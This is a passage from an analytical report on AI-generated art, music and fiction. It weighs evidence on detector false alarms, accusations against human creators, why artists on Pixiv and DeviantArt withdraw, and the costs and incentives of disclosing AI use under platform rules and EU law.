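The researchers recommend combining human judges with software, but on unaltered pictures, adding one expert's judgment to Hive's result raised the false-alarm rate from zero to 8%. The combination did better on images altered with Glaze, a tool artists use to stop AI models from copying their style. Hive flagged about 3% of human works altered with Glaze, so using the tool may make a picture slightly more likely to be mistaken for AI.

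These results are more than two years old. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites newer studies in which people still did only slightly better than guessing. The falling detection rates for newer AI images, described earlier, measure how often detectors miss AI images, not how often they flag human artists' work.

In music, Deezer likewise publishes how many tracks its detector flags, but not how many of those are by human musicians. Because about half of new uploads are AI-made, most flags would be right even if the detector were mediocre. But Deezer probably receives around 90,000 human-made tracks a day, and flagging one in 1,000 of them would mislabel about 90 daily.

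### Judging text

The best text detectors now seem to raise very few false alarms. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages by 99 well-known authors, all published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages, or roughly one in ten of the fiction. All three caught nearly all the AI text written from a simple prompt. When Epoch gave the AI models five passages by an author to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations overall, but only 1% to 5% of the fiction.

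A larger sample supports the low figure for Pangram. Visokay and colleagues ran a newer version on 20,100 webpages from a period when almost none should have contained AI text, and it flagged two. A free detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or 8%. An accusation based on an AI detector therefore means little unless the accuser names the detector.

Researchers can reliably measure false alarms only on work they know to be human, which usually means old work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of a set of academic papers from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of those writers may have used AI, so these percentages are not false-alarm rates.

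Even careful users can misread a low false-alarm rate. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger behind veryfineprint, who runs a small romance-book community, tested whether Pangram had simply memorised old books. The blogger bought 45 books that had never been digitised, cut off their spines and scanned them. Pangram flagged four of the 8,029 segments, all because the AI software that turned the scans into text had added tables that were not in the books. The test is a good one, but the post misinterprets Pangram's advertised false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. That rate is the chance that a human passage gets flagged, not the chance that a flagged passage is human. If 1% of passages were AI-made and Pangram caught them all, about one flag in 100 would be wrong.

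An 80,000-word novel would have about 220 segments of the length Pangram used, so roughly 2% of human-written novels would have at least one segment flagged by chance. If a community with 100 AI novels and 9,900 human ones banned every book with a flagged segment, it would ban books by more than 200 honest novelists. Moderators should look at how much of a book the software flags, not just whether it flags anything.

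They should also treat claims of partial AI use with more caution. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays written before ChatGPT. Both detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI", but the false-alarm rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts were also counted.

Non-native English speakers have had particular reason to worry about false accusations. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but warns that this may not apply to current detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that style still affects some detectors. It compared scores from 13 detectors for 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing, and editing changed the scores from seven of them by enough to matter. Some detectors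 rated the edited versions as more like AI and others as less, so hiring an editor is not a reliable defence.

People can still deliberately fool good detection software. Alexios Mantzarlis, who investigates digital deception, told the Reuters Institute that he had produced 588 AI texts to exploit Pangram's weaknesses, such as rhyme and archaic language. Pangram classified 86% of them as human. He thinks it is probably a solid tool for estimating how much of a large collection is AI text, but is "extremely worried" about people using it to judge individuals.

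*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) found that people who often write with AI are much better at recognising its prose than those who rarely or never do. The inexperienced judges were also overconfident. Dibia cites a study of poetry in which readers were right only 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. An accuser's confidence is therefore weak evidence, but their experience with AI writing may make an accusation more credible.

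### Who comes under suspicion

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, by Kowe Kadoma, Danaé Metaxa and Mor Naaman, measured how much readers suspected AI use in text written by people. In three experiments, 940 Americans judged press releases attributed to invented freelancers, whose names and photographs suggested their gender, race or nationality. People had written all the texts, but the researchers edited half to sound more like AI, for example by changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers".

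| Freelancers compared | Share of judgements that AI wrote the text |
|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% |
| White and Black | 40.2% and 37.2% |
| East Asian and white American | 42.0% and 35.1% |

In an experiment with press releases, participants suspected men more than women, mainly when the text sounded like AI. The difference between white and Black freelancers could easily be due to chance. Participants suspected East Asian freelancers more than white Americans, but this difference was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for writing style. By contrast, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) reports that pressure over AI use has fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and on new artists without a recognisable style. Results from press releases cannot show who gets accused in a fandom or a book market.

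Participants put their likelihood of hiring a freelancer at about 70 to 80 out of 100 when they felt sure a person had written the text, and at about 40 when they strongly suspected AI. They also rated suspected texts lower in quality. Both differences were similar for every group.

However, Kadoma and colleagues did not control which freelancers participants suspected of using AI. As in the second Airbnb experiment, dislike may have led to suspicion, so suspicion probably caused only part of the drop in hiring. The researchers also told participants that the freelancers might have used AI, which may have made participants more suspicious than usual. The third Airbnb experiment varied beliefs directly and found that trust fell by at most about five points in 100, but it did not measure hiring.

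### What accusations cost

People can rarely prove that a public accusation is false. The two Amazon reviewers who alleged AI use in books published before ChatGPT were almost certainly wrong, but most evidence about false accusations comes from artists' own accounts.

In the Chinese commission community, artists who lost a livestreamed drawing trial faced blacklists, public warnings and lost commissions. Some also lost their certification on commission platforms because of mass reporting. Some of these artists had probably used AI, but an artist wrongly judged to have used it would face the same penalties. One 18-year-old student, whose dispute ended without a verdict, reported the online abuse she received to the police, who opened a case for insult. She told Shen and colleagues that "people announce who won, but few ever speak of the psychological problems". Artists who posted videos to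 defend themselves sometimes made things worse, because accusers searched the videos for more signs of AI. The community also had few ways to restore the reputation of someone it had wrongly accused.

Western artists describe similar fears. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals, mostly in North America and Europe. One illustrator said that art directors "will blacklist immediately" anyone they catch using AI. Another had seen people falsely accuse artists of using AI, and now records the making of most of her pieces in case it happens to her. The survey doesn't show how common such accusations are. It may also have attracted artists with strong views, since the invitation said it was about AI's effect on their work.

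Fear of accusations can affect what people make. Some writers have started adding typos on purpose, according to the Reuters Institute. An artist quoted in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) said that friends who draw fan art now try to use a much more distinctive style. Shen and colleagues describe pressure to avoid changing styles, because a sudden change looks suspicious. Beginners who are still trying out styles will find it harder than established artists to be both distinctive and consistent, and they are also more likely to make the sort of mistakes that experts blame on AI.

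For an honest creator, the risk of a false accusation works like a pay cut. If each picture an illustrator posts has a 1% chance of drawing a false accusation that costs her the income from four pictures, she loses an average of 4% of her earnings. In the thin-margin example, the first drop in the offer was about this large, and it set off the collapse.

### When an accuser has better evidence

The gallery calculation assumes that someone judges every picture by its appearance alone, but many accusers do more than that. Shen and colleagues found that people with doubts usually kept quiet and those who spoke up often had specific evidence. One accuser noticed that a braided chain broke off where it met a string of beads. Another person described layered files with no rough painting beneath a highly finished detail. Accusers also compared disputed pictures with the artist's earlier work. One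 participant who had overseen disputes argued that people are less likely to challenge artists whose work has no visible problems. If so, AI works are more common among disputed pictures than in the gallery as a whole.

Extra evidence can make accusations much more accurate. AI made 87 of the 1,374 pictures that the 13% judge flagged. Suppose he checks each artist's earlier work for a sudden, unexplained jump in skill or style, and finds one behind 60% of the AI pictures but only 2% of the human ones. If he accuses artists only in those cases, his accusations cover about 52 AI pictures and 26 human ones. He is then right two times in three, instead of one time in 16.

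The 60% and 2% are invented, and the improvement depends on the two clues being independent. They may not be, because a beginner who tries a new style may draw odd hands and also depart sharply from her earlier work. If 10% of the wrongly flagged human pictures also showed such a departure, only 29% of the accusations would be right.

Specific evidence, such as the misaligned window latch, can also be weak, because people make that kind of mistake too. The strength of a clue depends on how much more often it appears in AI work than in human work. A chatbot's reply left in the middle of a chapter is strong evidence because it would hardly ever appear in a book that a person wrote alone, whereas dull prose is common in both.

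Dibia calls several specific accusations about the same book "corroborated suspicion". They are stronger evidence if each reviewer noticed something independently. But reviewers can read earlier reviews, and people in a forum thread have usually read the first accusation before they add their own. If ten of them only repeat it, the accusation is no more likely to be true.

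## Do human creators withdraw, and is distrust the reason?

Some human artists post less after AI images arrive on the sites they use. Economists have measured drops of about 10% on one large art site and 21% on another. The lemons argument predicts something like this, but so do explanations that don't involve distrust. AI pictures may take viewers away from human ones, or artists may hold work back so that AI companies can't train on it.

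These explanations make different predictions:

| | Distrust | Competition | Fear of AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of labelling every AI work | Prevents most of the loss | Leaves much of the loss | Makes little difference |
| How the audience treats human works | Gives them less per view | Looks at fewer of them | No change |
| The same artist's posts on other sites | Fall wherever viewers can't tell who made a picture | Fall wherever similar AI pictures are common | Fall only on sites the artist connects with training |

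### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

The largest of these studies, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026), looks at Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art with over 100 million registered users. It examines what happened on Pixiv after October 3, 2022, when the writing service NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at anime pictures and cost as little as $10 a month.

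Artists' uploads can also change with the season or a site redesign, so Kim and colleagues compared the change after the launch among illustrators, who mostly post single pictures, with the change among comic artists. The generator was much less useful for comics because it couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel. In November 2022, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were. If illustrators' uploads fell relative to those of comic artists, AI is a likely reason. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

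The data cover about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of them later used AI for most of their work. In the six months from the launch, illustrators uploaded 10.1% less than if they had followed the comic artists' trend. They had averaged about one and a half posts a month, so the drop was roughly one post per illustrator over the six months.

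Commercial illustrators, who usually linked to a site where they sold work, cut their uploads by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for other illustrators. The most prolific 1% cut theirs by about 15%, while the less prolific half posted 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped some of the less prolific illustrators with sketches or details.

Illustrations also lost attention. Pixiv users can bookmark a picture to save it to their collection, and new bookmarks per illustration fell by 28 to 32% relative to comics.

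The comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path without the generator. Their uploads had moved together before the launch, which supports this. The comparison also assumes that AI hardly affected comics. If viewers tired of AI pictures turned to comics instead, the loss of bookmarks would look bigger than it was. If suspicion made people less generous to everyone on Pixiv, both groups would have lost equally and the comparison would have missed the effect.

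It also provides little evidence about people who quit. The data cover each artist only up to their last post, so someone who left for good in November 2022 drops out of the sample. The 10.1% mainly reflects artists who stayed but posted less.

Undisclosed AI work probably doesn't explain most of that drop. Pixiv requires uploaders to say whether AI generated a picture and shows viewers the answer. It also runs detection software, and members report pictures they suspect. Some uploaders probably still lied without being caught, but most of the AI pictures that competed with human illustrators were labelled.

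Competition fits the details better than distrust does. Most pictures on Pixiv show characters from an existing game, comic or series, and AI users favoured some of these franchises much more than others. Human illustrations lost more bookmarks in franchises with more AI pictures. Kim and colleagues' trend line implies that bookmarks per human picture would fall about 45% further in a franchise that gained one AI picture for every two illustrations it used to receive than in one that gained none. Uploads would fall only about 7% further, and that difference could be due to chance.

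Fans of a franchise full of AI pictures might also become more suspicious, so this doesn't rule out distrust. A better test would be whether people who saw a human-made picture became less likely to bookmark it, but Kim and colleagues measured bookmarks per post, not per view.

However, Pixiv's users still bookmarked labelled AI pictures. Among recent illustrations by established members, AI ones received about 63 bookmarks a month and human ones about 75. If bookmarks are a fair guide to what viewers value, L in the earlier two-type model would be about 84 when H is 100. An artist with a reservation return of 90 would then stay until the audience believed that AI made more than 60% of the works, compared with 12.5% when L was 20. Even a lot of hidden AI work would therefore do limited damage with such an audience.

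### The longer record on Pixiv

An earlier study covering a longer period, *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei and Tyson, 2024), analysed 15.2 million works posted on Pixiv between January 2022 and January 2024. The number of people posting human-made work there for the first time fell by about 4%, from 69,326 in the first four months of 2022 to 66,463 in the same months of 2023. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so AI may not be the cause.

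Wei found that people with older accounts stayed as active as before. This and the 10.1% drop could both be true, because a loss of one picture per artist every six months would be hard to see in site-wide totals.

The clearest withdrawal came in May 2023, when the number of new human-made works on Pixiv fell as artists left in protest at what they saw as the abuse of AI. Pixiv already required labels on AI pictures. That month it also banned the use of AI to imitate a particular artist's style and barred AI work from Fanbox, its paid subscription service. It made these changes in response to complaints from human artists, which suggests that the complaints were mainly about imitation and money.

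Comments held up better than bookmarks. The total number of comments stayed about the same after AI pictures arrived, and AI works received only 12% of them in 2023. This suggests human works as a group lost about an eighth of their comments. Wei thinks people may feel human creators are more connected to their work and so more worth talking to. If so, labels may have helped commenters find human creators, which would matter a lot in communities where attention is the reward for sharing work.

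### DeviantArt and the fear of training

DeviantArt, one of the oldest and largest online art sites, launched an image generator, DreamUp, on November 11, 2022, and by default made every artwork on the site available as training data. Many artists closed their accounts or stopped posting so that AI could not "steal" their work. DeviantArt reversed the default after two days, but the complaints continued, and in January 2023 artists sued DeviantArt and two AI companies.

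*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 craft artists, who post photographs of handmade things like jewellery, dolls and woodwork. None of the artists in either group had tagged any work as AI-made, and DeviantArt had featured all of them on its daily showcase before 2021. After DreamUp launched, the digital artists published 21% fewer works a month relative to the craft artists. Other analyses of the data give drops of 10% to 19%, so the exact size is uncertain.

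Lin then looked at 1,467 artists who also posted on Instagram. The digital artists among them published about 24% less on DeviantArt but only 6% less on Instagram, and the Instagram drop could easily be chance. They seem to have kept making art but shown less of it on DeviantArt.

Distrust does not explain this well. Instagram users can't easily tell who made a digital painting either, so artists who were losing income or praise to suspicion would have had reason to post less there too. Artists' fear that their work will be used to train AI explains it much better. Lin also describes research on a stock photo site that released 25,000 pictures for AI research. Photographers whose work was in the release cut their uploads by about 40%, although nothing had made buyers doubt who took their pictures.

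Lin checked whether some of the supposedly human artists were secretly using AI. DeviantArt adds an AI label when a file's metadata (hidden information about how it was made) shows that AI made it. Only four of about 8,000 artists who hadn't disclosed AI use had such a label. The check misses anyone who removed the metadata, but Lin points out that this group posted less, whereas secret AI users would probably have posted more.

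Lin's figures on attention come closest to a direct test of distrust. Views per work did not clearly change for digital artists relative to craft artists, and people who saw a work were about as likely as before to mark it as a favourite. If viewers had become suspicious of digital art, the favourite rate should have fallen. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to 15%. In the thin-margin example, an initial loss of less than 4% was enough to start the collapse.

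Lin's data also exclude artists who had already closed their accounts, so the study probably understates how many left. DeviantArt denies any mass exodus. Tubefilter (2026) reports the company's figures of nearly 110 million registered users, about three times as many as when the web company Wix bought the site, and $23 million in creator sales in 2025, 12 times the 2022 total. Registered users include people who signed up once and never came back, and the sales may include AI work. Even if the site grew overall, some of its earlier artists could still have left.

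### A market where sellers must label AI work

Competition from AI can drive human creators out even if buyers know which images are AI-made. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large marketplace where businesses and journalists license stock images. In December 2022, the marketplace began to accept AI images in some categories but not in others, such as pictures containing brand names. Sellers had to label AI images, buyers could see the labels, and every image cost the same.

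In the categories that allowed AI, the number of active sellers who did not use it fell by about 23% relative to the other categories. Sales of their images also fell, while total sales rose by 39%. Buyers who could see the labels still chose AI images.

Which artists left is also evidence against the lemons problem. In Akerlof's used-car market, the owners of the best cars leave first. In Goldberg and Lam's data, the average quality of new human-made images rose, which they take as a sign that weaker artists were leaving. But they measured quality by how well an image should sell, which isn't the same as the effort or skill behind it. On DeviantArt, Lin found no clear sign that better artists held back more work than others, or that artists held back their best pieces.

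Goldberg and Lam found that human and AI images coexisted more successfully among pictures of people, which they think is consistent with labels helping to prevent a lemons problem. But the marketplace required labels everywhere, so they could not compare it with a similar market without labels. Its buyers also mostly wanted a usable picture for an article or advert. A client who wants twenty hours of an artist's time might have paid little attention to the AI images if they were labelled.

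### Novels without labels

The self-published novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied are a better place to look for distrust, because none came with a disclosure about whether it contained AI text. The detector flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20% of the 14,419 books, and a smaller share in another 17%. It flagged nothing in the remaining 63%, which are the closest the study has to human-written books.

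The heavily AI-written books sold poorly on average. They made up a fifth of the titles but earned only 11% of launch revenue, counted from the first pre-orders to 90 days after release. But Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that books with no detected AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023. Among those that sold at least one copy, average launch revenue was lower for 2025 releases in seven of eight genre groups.

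The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where it rose by 35%. AI text reached that group latest and in the smallest amounts, so Chakrabarty and colleagues think a general market slump is unlikely to explain the losses elsewhere. But this is only one group, and fantasy may have become more popular for other reasons. The researchers describe all these comparisons as associations, not as proof that AI books caused the losses.

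Comparing books at the same age matters because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. It started almost empty, so much of the ninefold revenue growth mentioned earlier comes from adding more books. That growth is therefore weak evidence that readers still trusted the market.

Both distrust and competition could reduce what an honest novelist earns. Distrust would make readers wary of unknown authors, so beginners should lose more than writers with a following. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not report results separately for those two groups, and most of the sales they compared came before March 2026, when the cancellation of *Shy Girl* gave readers a well-known reason to be suspicious.

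Another result fits competition better than distrust. Books with no AI text had a smaller lead over AI-heavy books in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. Subscribers can try an unknown author at no extra cost. Human authors may have been losing readers who were happy to try anything, including AI books.

Undisclosed AI books can also hurt human authors without causing distrust. If a reader who wants a human-written romance unknowingly buys an AI one, she still trusts the market because she hasn't discovered or suspected the deception, but a human author has lost a sale that an honest label would have protected. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that AI books may sell better because their use of AI is undisclosed, but they had no data to test this.

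Falling revenue also doesn't show that authors are leaving. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) examined this using all 479,000 books that appeared in eight Amazon subcategories between 2008 and 2025. Authors who were active before AI writing tools spread did not withdraw, and they released more books after 2023. In a broader sample of Amazon e-books, the number and quality of books without detected AI text stayed about the same, even though more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text.

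Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but does not tell buyers. If hidden AI work quickly drove honest authors away, it should have done so on Amazon. Some of these authors may have released more books because they used AI themselves, although Reimers and Waldfogel found that inexperienced and less successful authors were most likely to use it. Others may have accepted lower earnings per book because they write mainly for pleasure or have nowhere better to sell.

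### What artists say about leaving

Artists talk about competition more than suspicion, at least when researchers ask about their careers. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 80% of the professional artists believed they were competing with AI, and 54% said it had reduced their income. A costume designer was planning a PhD outside art because her employers were replacing her with ChatGPT. Another artist had watched younger people give up because they saw no future in the work.

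In the survey's written comments, some artists worried about being suspected of using AI. One illustrator described the "pressure and anxiety in proving you are a real person now" and thought that people online had begun to look at art mainly to work out whether it was AI. The multiple-choice results that Jiang and colleagues published don't cover this, so we can't tell from the survey how common such worries are or whether they make anyone quit. Suspicion of AI may help some artists. One who also makes traditional prints said that AI art had "just brought me more customers" because people cared about handmade things.

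An artist can have more than one reason to withdraw. Artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* objected to AI companies training on people's work without consent, and some also felt they had to prove that their own work was real. If one of them stopped posting, a count of uploads would not show which concern was the reason.

The most direct evidence that suspicion makes people withdraw comes from the Chinese commission community. Shen and colleagues report that some artists who lost a livestreamed drawing trial deleted their accounts, hid their posts or refunded earlier clients. But these artists left after the community had judged them personally, and some had probably used AI, whereas the lemons argument is about honest artists whom nobody has accused. Some of the accused may not have left for good, since one participant pointed out that an artist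 who can open one new account "can open five".

### How to separate distrust from competition

None of the measured withdrawal can be confidently attributed to distrust. On Pixiv and the stock image site, distrust probably explains only a small part, because AI works were labeled and competition accounts for most of the pattern. On DeviantArt, anger about training seems to be the main reason. Novels were the only large test in which AI works were unlabeled, and established authors kept publishing.

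That is good evidence that human creators can withdraw for reasons that have little to do with hidden AI work, but much weaker evidence that distrust is harmless. Nobody has taken similar measurements in a fan fiction archive or a critique group, where members care more about who made a work and can't respond to lower rewards by selling more copies.

To isolate distrust, researchers need a case where the audience learns about hidden AI works but the number of AI works stays the same, such as an exposure. Suppose moderators announce that a popular member of an art forum has been posting AI pictures for a year. The announcement adds no AI pictures to the forum, so human artists face no new competition, and the risk that somebody will train on their work doesn't change. Researchers could compare the forum with similar ones that had no exposure, and check whether viewers of other members' pictures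 become less likely to comment. If they do, and the honest artists who lose the most comments are then the most likely to stop posting, distrust is probably the reason.

Forums that investigate their members may already be unusually suspicious, so an experiment would be better. A platform could check a sample of works in each of several hundred groups and announce the estimated share of AI works to each group on a randomly chosen date. The groups still waiting would serve as controls. Introducing labels at random would also be useful, but the results would be harder to interpret because labels would do more than reduce distrust. They would also win back buyers whom hidden AI works had misled, and might discourage people from posting AI work at all.

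Researchers would also have to count the people who quit completely, which the Pixiv and DeviantArt studies could not do well, and follow them to other sites, as Lin did with Instagram. They would need a lot of data, because even with more than 233,000 artworks, Lin could not have reliably detected a 4% fall in how often viewers marked a picture as a favourite.

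## Does asking creators to disclose AI use work?

Accurate labels on every AI work would solve the lemons problem, though not the problem of competition. But most labels rely on creators to disclose their own AI use, and those who do often lose money or respect.

### Who has to tell whom

Platforms that ask about AI differ in how they find out and in what they pass on to the audience:

| Platform | Who reports the AI use | What the audience sees |
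|---|---|---|
| Pixiv | The uploader, with checks by software and other members | A label, and a filter that hides AI works |
| DeviantArt | The uploader, or the file's metadata | A label |
| Steam | The game's developer | A description on the store page |
| Amazon's self-publishing service | The author | Nothing |
| Deezer | Deezer's own detector | A label |

Since January 2024, Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, has required developers to disclose their use of AI. They must describe any content that AI tools helped to make during development and any that AI generates while the game is running. According to the *Content Survey* from Valve, which owns Steam, staff compare the answers with the game before its release, but they often can't tell from the game's content how it was made.

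Valve reworded Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reports that developers needn't mention tools that only make their work more efficient, such as coding assistants. In a survey described in PC Gamer's *9/10 game devs think generative AI use should be more fully disclosed*, 88.4% of games workers thought Valve should make developers declare any use of generative AI.

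Authors have less reason to lie in a private declaration, like the one Amazon requires, because readers don't see it. For the same reason, it doesn't help a reader choose between two novels. At most, Amazon could use the declarations to publish the overall share of AI books, which might calm readers who overestimate it.

Platforms can label AI content without the uploader's cooperation, but they miss a lot of it. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads received a label. These should have been easy to detect, because every file carried a standard watermark or metadata showing that AI had made it.

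### How many creators comply

Nobody has a good estimate of what share of creators disclose their AI use when asked, because that would require counting the AI works whose makers didn't disclose it. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 games on Steam had disclosed AI use by February 2026. About one in five games released in 2025 did so. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) treats such figures as minimums, since developers report their own AI use and Valve enforces its disclosure rule loosely.

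Thousands of developers have disclosed AI use, but some disclosures are too vague to be useful. Bazzaz and Cooper describe a study of 584 Steam disclosures, which ranged from a single vague phrase to a detailed explanation.

Hardly anyone seems to tell their audience about AI use when they don't have to. None of the novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample came with a disclosure, although a fifth were heavily AI-written. The novelists who used AI may have told Amazon, so the lack of a disclosure to readers doesn't show that they broke a rule.

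Surveys of AI use can't show how often creators break disclosure rules either. *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) cites a 2024 Adobe survey in which about 83% of creative professionals said they used AI in their work. Much of that use may be brainstorming or tidying up, which many disclosure rules don't cover.

### What European law requires

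The transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. A law that came into force in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the new law did not change the substance of the transparency duties.

Companies that make AI generators must mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal* gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for generators already on the market in August, so this duty has only just taken full effect. The business federation FEDIL says that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and that nobody has to label content published before the rules applied.

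People who publish AI content have much narrower duties. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* lists chatbots, deepfakes (AI images, recordings or videos that could pass for real ones) and undisclosed AI-generated news as the main things the rules cover for ordinary users. LeeYouk notes that the Act adapts its disclosure rules for works that are evidently artistic, fictional or satirical, and Usercentrics mentions an exemption for text under editorial control. Someone who posts an AI-written story to a fan fiction archive therefore probably has no duty under the Act to tell readers.

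China has gone further with a September 2025 regulation that requires labels on all AI-generated text, audio, video and images, according to *Implied Authenticity Effect?* by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan. The regulation also penalises people who remove labels or label human work as AI.

### What honesty costs

The disclosure penalty is the loss in trust, ratings or income that follows when a creator says they used AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on the loss of trust, with more than 5,000 participants. They judged people and organisations such as professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds. In every experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't.

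*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports some of the drops in trust that follow disclosure. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or when a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss mainly to a feeling that using AI for the task isn't legitimate, and a compulsory rule doesn't change that feeling, even if it makes disclosure routine. Trust also fell, though less, among participants who liked technology.

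Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), an article by the researchers, suggests that disclosure may therefore be the better policy. That follows only if exposure is fairly likely, because a person who hides AI use and is never found out loses no trust.

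Disclosing AI use can hurt even a famous creator's reputation. Anand Benegal, Lynne Vincent and Joel Carnevale played people a short piece of music for a video game. They told some listeners that the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it and others that a first-year music student had. They also told some listeners in each group that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology". Carnevale reports that this hurt the reputations of both Zimmer and the student, although listeners assumed that Zimmer had relied less on AI. According to FIU's *AI may boost productivity — but it can hurt a creator’s reputation* (2026), Zimmer has said he wouldn't compose with AI, so listeners who knew this may have found the claim especially jarring.

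In a second experiment, participants read about an advertising employee known for creative ideas. Admitting to using AI for creative work damaged the employee's reputation, while admitting to using it only for administrative tasks did somewhat less damage. An employee who said they avoided AI on principle did no better than one who said nothing.

That last result is discouraging for honest artists. Saying "I don't use AI" does little to prove it, because people who do use AI can say the same thing just as easily. However, the participants had no particular reason to suspect the employee. In a forum where members often accuse each other, an artist who refuses to answer the question might look worse than one who denies using AI.

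Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) also found that people were persistently biased against creative work once they knew AI was involved.

### The penalty in a real market

The experiments asked people to judge strangers on very little information, whereas reviews on Steam come from customers who have used the product. Bazzaz and Cooper compared 166,745 reviews of games that disclosed generative AI with 341,447 reviews of games with procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels or worlds by following its designers' rules. Players recommended the AI games less often. In a closer reading of 600 reviews that mentioned AI, the researchers found that players took its use as a sign that the developer had invested little in the game.

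Something other than the AI label may have put players off. Paid AI games cost about $10 on average, compared with nearly $15 for other paid games, so they may simply have been more modest. Bazzaz and Cooper also point out that players once called procedural generation "soulless" but later came to expect it in some genres.

Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, used a closer comparison group of games from similar categories that did not disclose AI. They searched negative reviews for words such as "generative", "stolen" and "lazy", and found a rate of 22% for games with an AI disclosure and 17% for games without one. The difference could be chance, partly because only 19 games without a disclosure had enough negative reviews to include.

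*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* found that the typical game from 2024 or 2025 that disclosed AI use had about 86% positive reviews. That figure excludes games with fewer than ten reviews, and it can't show how many customers saw the disclosure and bought something else.

### When it pays to hide

Suppose a creator has used AI and is deciding whether to admit it. Let D be the disclosure penalty, p the chance that someone exposes the creator for hiding it, and S the sanction, meaning everything the creator would lose if exposed. A creator who cares only about the reward gains by hiding when

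p × S < D

Disclosing AI use pays only if the sanction for hiding it is larger than the income lost by disclosing, divided by the chance of being caught. If a creator loses 30 by disclosing and the chance of being caught is 5%, the sanction must exceed 600, which is the full income from six human-made pictures at 100 each.

| Disclosure penalty | Sanction needed at a 1% chance of exposure | At 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
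|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,600 | 320 | 80 | 32 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 600 | 150 | 60 |
| 80 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 160 |

The top row roughly matches Pixiv, where labelled AI pictures by established members received about 16% fewer bookmarks than human-made ones. The bottom row is the audience from the earlier two-type model, which would give 100 for a human work and 20 for an AI one. Members gain more by lying when their community cares more about who made a work, so disclosure rules are hardest to enforce in the communities that most want them.

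Many platforms can't impose sanctions this large. If a site only deletes the picture and makes the creator return the 100, a creator who would lose 30 by admitting AI use gains by hiding it when the chance of exposure is below 30%. If exposure costs twice as much as admission, hiding pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%.

Being caught hiding AI use also hurts some creators more than others. An illustrator with ten years of regular clients could lose her livelihood, while someone with a week-old anonymous account loses almost nothing and can open another. Disclosure rules therefore put the most pressure on established creators, who were probably not posting most of the hidden AI work.

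Harsher sanctions would also hurt honest artists, because some accusations are wrong. Suppose exposed creators lose 600, and each human-made picture has a 1% chance of a wrongful punishment. An honest artist then loses an average of 6 per picture. In the thin-margin community, where reservation returns run evenly from 90 to 100, that would drive out 60 of the 100 human creators, even if the threat stopped every AI user from hiding. With a 0.1% chance, only six would leave. Moderators therefore need a very low false-alarm rate before they raise the sanction.

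People are often more honest than this calculation implies. Matatov and colleagues found more admissions of AI use than accusations on Reddit, although admissions became rarer after August 2022. Some people feel bad about lying, and others enjoy showing what a new tool can do. A disclosure rule can help these people by telling them what the community expects, but it does much less to stop those who came to deceive.

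### The legal case for disclosure

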